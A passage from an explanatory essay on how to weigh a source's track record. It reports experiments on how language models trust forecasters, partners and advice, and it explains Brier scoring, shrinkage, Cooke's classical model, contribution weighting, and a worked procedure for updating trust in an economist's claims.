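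| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, where spirits exist | Spiritual causes, where spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
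| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

All six models used the record to judge new river forecasts. A listener who began with no view about either man would expect the better forecaster to be right 86 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, a gap of 36 points for a forecast that otherwise had even odds. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this gap, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record too little weight. Every model except Llama also gave the better forecaster much more credit on natural causes, but in the original version none gave him much more on spiritual ones.

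Part of that gap arises because the models gave spiritual explanations a probability of only 0 to 7 percent when nobody had endorsed them. Suppose the better forecaster's endorsement raises a natural explanation from 50 to 75 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. The same ratio would raise a spiritual explanation only from 5 to 14 percent, a gain of 9 points instead of 25, even if the model treated the forecaster's record as equally relevant to both. If a model gives spiritual explanations a probability of zero, as Qwen did, no endorsement can raise it.

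The version in which spirits exist tests this explanation because it raised the models' starting probabilities for spiritual causes to between 26 and 63 percent. Qwen then gave the better forecaster slightly more extra credit on spirits than on natural causes, so its original gap probably came from its prior beliefs. But most of the gap remained in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5. Sonnet gave natural and spiritual causes similar starting probabilities, 52.5 and 45.1 percent, and still gave the better forecaster four times as much extra credit on natural causes. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Playing a villager may have changed the models' answers in other ways, and all except Sonnet answered each prompt only once in this version.

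Several models did limit the record by subject, but their limits weren't sensible. Skill at predicting floods is little evidence of knowledge about hens and no evidence of knowledge about ghosts. Yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the better forecaster as much extra credit on the village's troubles as on river forecasts. They gave him less on the river's history and hidden features, such as whether the ford used to be deeper (13 and 19 points). If they were judging which skills the record demonstrated, they should have given him more credit on the river's history and hidden features than on the village's troubles. DeepSeek also became 31.5 points more inclined to accept claims about God and the afterlife when the better forecaster made them.

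An evaluator with such habits might apply the economist's whole inflation record to the claim about AI just because both sound like economics. Guan's other experiments also suggest that models judge which expertise is relevant to a claim by how the claim sounds. Most of the models found vague New Age statements more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist, unlike the people in an earlier study. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most of the models preferred the physicist. Both versions were meaningless, so neither speaker's expertise should have made them more credible.

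### When a good forecaster credits a spirit

In some versions, the better forecaster explained his success by saying either that he read a marked post in the water every morning or that a river spirit showed him what would happen. His record was the same in both cases, but crediting the spirit cut his advantage on natural causes in every model, by 5 to 18 points. In Sonnet, his advantage fell from 22.9 to 7.9 points. Crediting the spirit didn't give him any real authority on spiritual causes.

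The models lowered their trust in the man because his remark about the spirit seemed wrong, much as the listener does with the economist after the remark about AI. The man has 18 successful river forecasts but no record on fevers or hens, so lowering trust over one strange belief is easier to defend on those subjects than on the river.

Guan also had him credit an "intuitive sense" of the river. Haiku and Qwen penalised this as much as the spirit, so they seem to mark down any method that nobody could check. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised the spirit more than the intuition.

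Sonnet's behaviour in the village where spirits exist is the best evidence that a model can reason about what a record shows. The better forecaster's advantage on spiritual causes was 3 points when he said he used the measuring post and 14 points when he said a spirit guided him. The effect was in the same direction for all eight events. In a world with spirits, 18 correct forecasts that he credited to a river spirit would be some evidence that he can talk to spirits. The other models didn't clearly make this inference.

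### Deciding whether to rely, check or pay for protection

Guan's questions about fevers and hens have no right answers, so the results can't show exactly how much credit was correct. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem with 324 scenarios whose rules fully determine the best choice. In each, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or pay for a backup.

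In one scenario, a model must decide whether to delegate a job of type X to a partner that has already done one job of type X and then one of type Y. The partner is either good or weak at each type. A good partner succeeds 90 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent. The partner starts with a 70 percent chance of being good at X, which rises to 87.5 percent if the first job succeeds. A software change may then have altered its skill at X, which lowers the figure to 72.5 percent. The last job therefore has a 73.5 percent chance of success. Failure would mean a loss of 12, so delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, compared with 3.50 for using a backup. The model should delegate even if the partner has just failed at Y, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

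A model that let the failure at Y lower its trust on X might pay for the backup by mistake. This rarely happened. In five pairs of histories, including this one, the evidence differed but the best decision was the same. Five of the seven models chose correctly in all five pairs, and the other two did so in four. But the prompt for the X and Y jobs stated that the two skills were independent. In the economist's case, nobody tells the evaluator how closely skill at inflation is related to skill at AI, and working that out is the hard part.

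The models differed more on the full set of scenarios. The table shows how often each got all three decisions right and how often it made two common mistakes.

| Model | All three decisions right | Needless tests (out of 32) | Short-sighted first choices (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 3 |
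| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 |

A test of a partner is worth buying only if its result could change a later decision and the expected saving exceeds the fee. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by an average of 0.046.

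The short-sighted choices saved a little money immediately but gave up the chance to learn about a partner. In one scenario, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or follow only one adviser. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.84 against 1.86) but revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, and lowered the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet usually missed such opportunities, but in seven closely matched scenarios that offered the information as a separate audit, it bought the audit every time.

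Some models also bought too much protection. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner's success and switch to one that rewarded good performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

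In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that their partners were good or weak. Haiku corrected six of its mistakes but made five new ones, and Luna corrected four but made three new ones. A correct estimate of trust evidently isn't enough if the model can't work out how to use it.

### How the listener's own ability changes the value of advice

The best use of a source also depends on who is listening. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, express this with four probabilities. Let *G* be the chance that a model answers correctly alone, *P*₊ the chance after it hears a correct answer, and *P*₋ the chance after it hears a wrong one. If the source is right with probability *r*, the model's accuracy after consulting it is *rP*₊ + (1 − *r*)*P*₋. As long as correct advice helps more than wrong advice, consulting the source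 improves accuracy only if

$$r>\frac{G-P_-}{P_+-P_-}$$

Suppose a weak model is right 20 percent of the time alone, 90 percent after correct advice and 15 percent after wrong advice. Any source that is right more than about 7 percent of the time will help it. A strong model might be right 95 percent of the time alone, 99 percent after correct advice and 40 percent after wrong advice. A source must be right more than 93 percent of the time to help it. A source that is right 80 percent of the time would raise the weak model's accuracy from 20 to 75 percent and lower the strong model's from 95 to 87, so no rule based only on the source can be best for both models.

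The same problem arises within a single model, because some questions are harder for it than others. In arithmetic tests of nine models, giving the models a slightly wrong answer raised accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent on problems they almost never solved alone, but cut it from 76 to 22 percent on problems they usually solved.

An ideal Bayesian would never expect to lose accuracy by hearing advice, because they would give it only as much weight as it deserved. The models lost accuracy because they accepted too many wrong answers. On a set of logic puzzles, they adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked to check them separately.

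Still, a model that can't judge its own ability should usually consult a good source. Compared with consulting a source only where it helped, always consulting one that was right 80 percent of the time lowered the models' accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

The source's typical mistakes matter too. When Gemma-4-31B was given its own most common wrong answers by an outside source, it accepted them 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for similar wrong answers. Advice from a model with the same weaknesses is therefore more dangerous than you would expect from its error rate. All nine models also accepted wrong answers more readily when a user wrote "my calculator showed" the number than when the user only claimed to believe it. Anyone can type those words, so this extra trust is easy to exploit.

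### Judging research by its content

An evaluator that could judge a claim on its merits would need the source's record less. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this ability in AI models, using proposals for AI safety research. A model saw two proposals and had to predict which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time on 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

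Even the 60 percent may be partly luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would typically score about 60 percent. Fable 5's score did rise from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, which suggests some real ability. But Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

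The models' judgments were easily swayed by irrelevant details. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

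The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard too. Ten researchers rated the proposals, and at first they agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement reached 77 percent only after they had discussed their differences, and only among confident judgments with a large gap in scores. They had 90 minutes for the first ratings of 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with experts and can't show which proposals would have succeeded.

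An AI evaluator this weak at judging content should hardly ever distrust a researcher because it rates a proposal poorly. Suppose a researcher with a record of beta(18,2) says that proposal A is better than B, and an evaluator that is right 60 percent of the time rates B higher. The evaluator gives the researcher's claim a prior probability of 0.40, so in the model with degrees of reliability, trust in the researcher falls only from 0.900 to 0.898. Even if the evaluator were right 77 percent of the time, trust would fall only to 0.892.

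This is a good argument for giving evaluators a researcher's track record, but *TASTE* didn't test whether that would help. An AI model wrote all the proposals, so none had a human author with a record. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of researchers' past preferences, the models often relied on crude clues, such as which techniques a researcher liked. An evaluator with a list of past projects might similarly reward researchers for working on whatever had succeeded before.

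## How to score and weight a track record

So far the listener has counted each of the economist's forecasts as right or wrong. That works for forecasts stated without a probability, but a forecast such as "a 70 percent chance that inflation will fall below 3 percent" needs a score that depends on the probability given.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone always certain and always wrong scores 1. The table shows an invented record of forty inflation forecasts.

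| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the event that happened adds 0.9², or 0.81, and the nine that didn't add 0.01 each. The four rows add up to 6.0, so the average per forecast is 0.15.

Suppose the forecaster now gives a 95 percent chance to something that doesn't happen. This adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the total, which is close to the worst possible score for one question. Yet the average rises only to 6.90/41, or about 0.168. The forecaster would have to miss like this seven times in a row to have a worse average than someone who always says 50 percent.

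The record is also perfectly calibrated, because the events happened exactly as often as the forecaster said they would. But someone who said 50 percent forty times would be perfectly calibrated too, since half of these events happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a formula that separates calibration from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Let *f* be the share of all *N* events that happened. For each group of forecasts μ with the same stated probability *q*, let *N* with the subscript μ be the number of forecasts and *f* with that subscript the share that came true. Then

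$$\text{Brier score}=f(1-f)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_\mu N_\mu(f_\mu-f)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_\mu N_\mu(q_\mu-f_\mu)^2$$

The first term depends only on the events. The second rewards the forecaster for sorting them into groups with different outcomes, and the third penalises poor calibration. For the forty forecasts, the score is again 0.25 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.15.

Judging by calibration alone can favour the less useful forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical papal election with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. The second is worse calibrated, since one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten, but obviously knew more. The Brier score,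 where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with 0.0085 for the second and 0.0099 for the first.

People who think false certainty deserves a larger penalty than the Brier score gives it can use the log score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 3.0 for a miss at 95 percent and 6.9 for a miss at 99.9 percent, though their Brier scores are almost the same. A miss at 100 percent gets an infinite penalty, so no later success can make up for it.

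### Easy and hard questions

A forecaster who always states an event's true chance, *b*, will have an average Brier score of about *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5 percent chance. An average of 0.15 would therefore be excellent for coin tosses but terrible for the 5 percent events.

This also gives forecasters a reason to avoid hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster who wants to lower an average score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even when they know that probability exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.15 should skip questions with probabilities between about 18 and 82 percent.

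The simplest remedy is to compare people only on questions they all answered. When that isn't possible, one can adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula used by ForecastBench, a forecasting test for AI models:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{Brier score}-\text{difficulty of the question}+\text{average difficulty}$$

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* uses a prediction market's Brier score as the difficulty of any question that also appears on that market. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead subtracts the score of the median forecast from the last 11 people to answer the question. Suppose one economist averages 0.15 on questions with a difficulty of 0.20, and another averages 0.10 on questions with a difficulty of 0.08. If the average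 difficulty is 0.14, subtracting each economist's question difficulty and adding that average gives adjusted scores of 0.09 and 0.16. The first economist has the lower adjusted score and is therefore the better forecaster.

Subtracting the crowd's score also removes the penalty for mistakes that everyone made. That is fair when ranking forecasters but misleading when deciding how much to trust any one of them. For example, most forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores. The one who underestimated them least would have an excellent adjusted score, even though their forecasts were too low.

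### How many forecasts it takes to tell two experts apart

Short track records mostly reflect luck. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he probably got lucky. His rule of thumb is that if two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, chance alone makes the gap between their average scores over *N* independent yes-or-no questions vary with a standard deviation of at most δ/√*N*. If their forecasts differ by about 0.1, a gap after 100 questions should exceed 0.02 before anyone takes it seriously.

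Real differences in skill are often smaller than that. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), one forecaster's probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points and another's by 20. The better one has only about a 75 percent chance of winning a 100-question tournament.

MacKay's rule gives nearly the same answer. The expected gap between the two forecasters' scores is 0.20² − 0.15², or 0.0175. If their errors are independent, their forecasts differ by about 0.25, so the standard deviation of the gap after 100 questions is 0.025. With forty questions, the better forecaster scores better only about two times in three, and raising that to 95 percent takes roughly 550 questions. A single miss on a 95 percent forecast moved the average of forty forecasts by 0.018, about as much as the expected gap between these two forecasters.

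Hardly any economist has 550 checked forecasts, and forecasts that depend on the same events provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A listener can therefore rarely tell which of two good economists is better, but needs far fewer forecasts to tell a good economist from a hopeless one.

### Short records

Since short records are mostly luck, the best estimate of someone's skill lies between their own average and the average of comparable experts. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. With *n* forecasts, it is

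$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n\times\text{own average}+k\times\text{group average}}{n+k}$$

where *k* is the number of forecasts at which the two averages deserve equal weight. It equals the variance of one person's scores from question to question, divided by the variance of true skill between people. In the record of forty forecasts, single scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If experts' true averages vary by 0.035, *k* is 0.22²/0.035², or about 40.

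Suppose comparable economists average 0.20 on the same questions. The table compares the forecaster who has made forty forecasts with a newcomer who has made five, before and after each gets a forecast wrong at 95 percent confidence.

| Forecasts so far | Average | Estimate after shrinkage | Average after the miss | Estimate after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.168 | 0.184 |
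| 5 | 0.050 | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.199 |

The newcomer's average looks three times as good, but the longer record is still a better reason for trust. Shrinkage also prevents an overreaction to the newcomer's first big mistake, because the mistake nearly quadruples the average but raises the shrunken estimate by only 0.016.

The beta distribution in the earlier calculations already includes some shrinkage. Seventeen correct claims out of eighteen is 94 percent, but starting from beta(1,1) reduced trust to 90 percent because it pulled the estimate towards 50 percent. An average for comparable experts is a better starting point if the listener can find one. Deciding who is comparable is difficult, since the economist might belong with inflation forecasters, people who study technology, or commentators who say surprising things.

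### The errors people remember

A listener who relies on memory doesn't have a fair sample of the record. Suppose critics repeat an economist's failures so often that the listener hears of 90 percent of them but only 5 percent of the successes. If the economist made 100 forecasts and got 90 right, the listener will hear of nine failures and four or five successes, so the economist will seem to be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

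In principle, the listener could correct for this by multiplying the apparent odds of success by 18, the ratio of 90 to 5. But nobody knows these percentages for a real economist, and they will differ for an economist the listener likes. It is safer to choose the forecasts by a fixed rule before looking at the outcomes, such as taking every forecast in the economist's annual outlook for the last ten years.

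News archives are a poor substitute because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, they mostly report things that happened. A forecaster who correctly said that a bank wouldn't fail will seldom appear in them.

Forecasts with distant deadlines create another bias. The economist's claim about AI could fail by 2030 if growth takes off, but it can't come true before 2035. If the listener tallies the forecasts settled by 2030, such questions can only count against people who doubted big changes and in favor of people who expected them. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one test for AI forecasters. They recommend using only questions that could have been settled either way by the scoring date.

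### Cooke's classical model

An expert without a useful record can take a test. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed for engineering risks, experts estimate about ten quantities from their own field. The experts don't know the true values, but the researchers do or soon will. For each quantity, the experts typically give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

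The method scores these answers in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's misses would be if the ranges were as good as the expert says. Roughly, a well-calibrated expert would miss three or more answers out of ten about 7 percent of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000 tries. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert can be right just by giving a very wide range, such as inflation between 0 and 50 percent. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight.

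In Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In a typical study, the best expert's accuracy score was hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst's.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares these weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. The performance weights scored higher in 32 of them when Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. This test favors the performance weights, so they also set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and judged the results on the rest, for every possible split. The performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their average advantage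 in the combined score was a factor of 1.4, down from 3.4 in the first test.

On the new questions, the performance-weighted combinations were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones, but they scored better overall because they were about twice as informative. Someone who mainly wants to avoid nasty surprises might therefore prefer equal weights.

Other researchers found weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. The performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

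Colson and Cooke reply that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another says 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the combined forecast gives only a 32 percent chance to the tail that was left out. Removing a head causes the same error in reverse, so the combined forecast favors the wrong side every time.

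They are right that this test is biased, but their example also shows a real weakness. On a new toss, the reweighted forecast would lean the wrong way half the time and would still do worse on average than equal weights. With only ten test questions, the weights can reflect a good deal of luck.

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) reports Soll and Larrick's objection that such weights rely too much on a few people, which is risky if the test questions differ from the real ones. In 12 of the 33 studies, one version of the method only picked the best single expert. The researchers could seldom check answers to the real questions, so even the better tests show only that how well experts answer some test questions predicts how well they answer others. Doing well on ten questions about AI in 2027 would be some evidence about the economist's judgment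 of 2035, but nobody knows how much.

### Weighting people by what they add to a group

Budescu and Chen weight people by how much they improve a group's forecast. They score the group's average forecast with and without each person, and average the difference over all the questions that person answered. People who make the forecast worse get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their contribution.

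Suppose two economists give an event a 30 percent chance, a third gives it 90 percent, and it happens. The group's average of 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25. Without the third economist, the average would be 30 percent and the score 0.49, so the third economist improved it by 0.24. If all three had said 90 percent, removing any one of them would not have changed the score.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on volunteers who forecast current events, using a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher scores are better. Among 420 people who had each forecast at least ten of 104 events, equal weights scored 83.7, contribution weights 88.3, and weights based on each person's own past score 77.4. They explain that people with the same information tend to succeed and fail together, so it is hard to tell from individual scores who knows more. That explains why weighting by past score might not help,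 but not why it did worse than equal weighting.

In that test, the researchers left out the event they were predicting but used later events to set the weights. When they then predicted 90 new events using only past ones, contribution weights beat equal weights on 71. Contribution weights did worse on the economic questions, scoring 78.6 against 83.7 for equal weights, though there were only 16 such questions.

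A second study, closer to the economist's case, used forecasts of inflation and growth that professionals had given the European Central Bank over 13 years. Contribution weights raised the score for inflation from 57.9 to 61.0. For growth, they raised it from 53.4 to 54.5, still below the 57.2 that someone would have scored by giving every possible range the same probability. The group had too little expertise in forecasting growth for any weighting rule to help much.

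Of the forecasters, 27 percent helped the group on both inflation and growth, 32 percent helped on neither, and 41 percent helped on just one. If helping on one had been unrelated to helping on the other, about half would have helped on just one. This suggests a weak connection even between closely related economic subjects, although luck and the lack of skill on growth would make a stronger connection look weak.

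Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. Chen's *Contribution weighted model* reports that the method works best when training or teamwork has produced real expertise in the group.

Choosing the right people mattered more than weighting them precisely. The best inflation forecasts came from a plain average of the top six contributors, but averages of fewer than three people did worse than the average of the whole group.

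A person's contribution to a group's accuracy doesn't measure how far to trust that person alone. Of the 76 inflation forecasters with at least ten forecasts, 15 improved the group's accuracy on average but scored worse alone than someone who knew nothing. They were useful because their mistakes differed from everyone else's. Budescu and Chen accept that someone who must pick a single expert should choose by individual accuracy.

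### How a weighting rule changes what experts say

These methods assume that experts say what they think, but experts who know how listeners will judge them may change what they say. In the model in *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), customers can't observe a news source's quality directly, so they reasonably think better of one that reports what they already expected. News firms therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs. This can happen even when it leaves everybody worse off, including the firms.

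The economist faces the same temptation to say what the listener expects. In the model with degrees of reliability, where the listener starts from a beta(18,2) prior, the listener's trust falls from 0.900 to 0.881 if the economist denies that AI will affect growth. It would rise to 0.904 if the economist predicted an effect, which the listener already thinks is 90 percent likely. An economist who cared only about looking reliable would predict the effect, whatever they believed.

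Checking the outcome reverses the incentive. Trust in the economist will end at 0.905 if the claim proves true and 0.857 if it proves false. An economist who is 70 percent sure there will be no effect can therefore expect trust of 0.890 from saying so and 0.871 from saying the opposite. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when customers get independent evidence of what happened.

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score is proper. If someone believes *p* and states *q*, the expected score is

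$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. An economist who believes 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 from saying so, 0.25 from retreating to 50 percent and 0.27 from exaggerating to 95. Counting how often someone was on the right side of 50 percent isn't proper, because 51 and 99 percent would earn the same credit.

Even a proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts if only the winner gets a reward. Forecasters who are slightly behind can then improve their chance of winning by gambling on extreme answers. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes single-prize contests that avoid this problem, but a simpler solution is to reward everyone in proportion to their score.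 An AI evaluator that always relies on the top-ranked source creates the same incentive as a winner-takes-all contest.

Budescu and Chen's rule would have a similar flaw if forecasters knew the rule. Suppose five forecasters say 50 percent and a sixth believes 60. The sixth contributes most by raising the group's average to 60 percent. That would require an answer of 110 percent, so the sixth's best answer is 100. The volunteers in the study saw a leaderboard based on participation and accuracy, so the results don't show what would happen if people competed on contribution.

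### When mistakes matter less

Sometimes the listener wants ideas from a source, not a verdict. In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander (2019) complains about people who lost all respect for the psychologist Steven Pinker because of what he said about AI. He argues we should value thinkers for their best ideas and not dismiss them for their worst. A source that produces brilliant ideas half the time and nonsense the other half is very useful, especially if the nonsense is obvious.

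The argument depends on being able to test the ideas. Suppose one idea in ten is worth $100, the other nine are false, and testing each idea costs $5. Testing all ten costs $50 and brings in $100. But if someone treats the same source as an authority and acts on all ten ideas without testing them, and each false one does $30 of damage, they gain $100 and lose $270. Alexander himself recommends more caution about ideas that are harmful or impossible to test.

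Judging people by their best work favours those who publish a lot, since anyone who makes enough guesses will have a spectacular success. This does no harm if people test each new idea, but it misleads listeners who take the success as a reason to believe the next idea without testing it.

The economist's remark can be useful even if it is wrong, because it might lead the listener to ask how large an effect on growth would have to be before anyone could measure it. But anyone who plans investments around the remark is relying on the economist as an authority, and should judge the economist by the whole track record.

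### A procedure

After the first surprise, the economist's listener or an AI evaluator could follow these steps to revise how much weight to give the economist's claims on each subject. The figures for comparable economists are invented.

1. **Write down the claim and its probability.** The listener records "no measurable effect of AI on economic growth by 2035", together with the statistics that will settle it. The listener's first figure was 10 percent, but allowing for a 30 percent chance that their picture of AI is guesswork raises it to 22 percent. An AI evaluator should record its figure before it sees who made the claim.

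2. **Collect the record by a fixed rule, one subject at a time.** From ten years of annual outlooks, the listener takes every forecast whose deadline has passed. There are 20 about inflation, of which 18 were right, and none about AI.

3. **Compare the record with other people's and shrink it.** Comparable economists got 16 of the same 20 inflation questions right, or 80 percent. The listener gives this average the weight of ten forecasts, which means starting from beta(8,2). Adding the economist's own record gives beta(26,4), a trust of 0.87. On AI, comparable economists are right 60 percent of the time. This economist is 7 points better than average on inflation, and a correlation of 0.3 between the subjects carries over 2 of them, so trust on AI is 0.62.

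4. **Update once for the surprising claim.** With a trust of 0.62, the economist's word raises the probability of the claim from 0.22 to 0.32. The claim then counts as 0.32 of a success. Trust on AI also has the weight of ten forecasts, so it becomes (6.2 + 0.32)/11, or 0.59. The listener shouldn't use this lower figure to discount the same claim again.

5. **Ask what would explain a mistake.** If the economist just doesn't know much about AI, trust on inflation stays at 0.87. If a client is paying for the remark, it should fall.

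6. **Turn trust into a weight.** The weight is the likelihood ratio of the economist's word on a new yes-or-no claim, or trust divided by one minus trust. It is now 1.5 on AI and 6.5 on inflation.

7. **Ask for forecasts that someone can check soon.** As in Cooke's method, the listener asks the economist ten separate questions about AI that will have answers within a year. Suppose the economist gets eight right. The listener goes back to the trust of 0.62 from step 3, adds the ten results and then redoes step 4, which gives a trust of 0.70.

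8. **Replace the estimate when the outcome arrives.** If the claim about growth proves false, the listener removes the fraction of a success it had counted as and enters a failure instead. Trust on AI then falls to 0.68.

| Stage | Trust on AI | Weight on AI | Trust on inflation | Weight on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First impression | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| After looking up the record | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 6.5 |
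| After the surprising claim | 0.59 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 6.5 |
| After ten test questions on AI | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.87 | 6.5 |
| If the claim proves false | 0.68 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 6.5 |

Trust in the expert's claims about AI falls mostly because a check of their record finds nothing about AI. The remark itself lowers trust by only 3 points, and good answers to ten test questions more than make up for that.

An AI evaluator should do this arithmetic in code, since several models identified the better record but then did not use it. Operators can check that the evaluator uses the weights by giving it two sources that disagree, then swapping the sources' records and seeing whether its answer changes.
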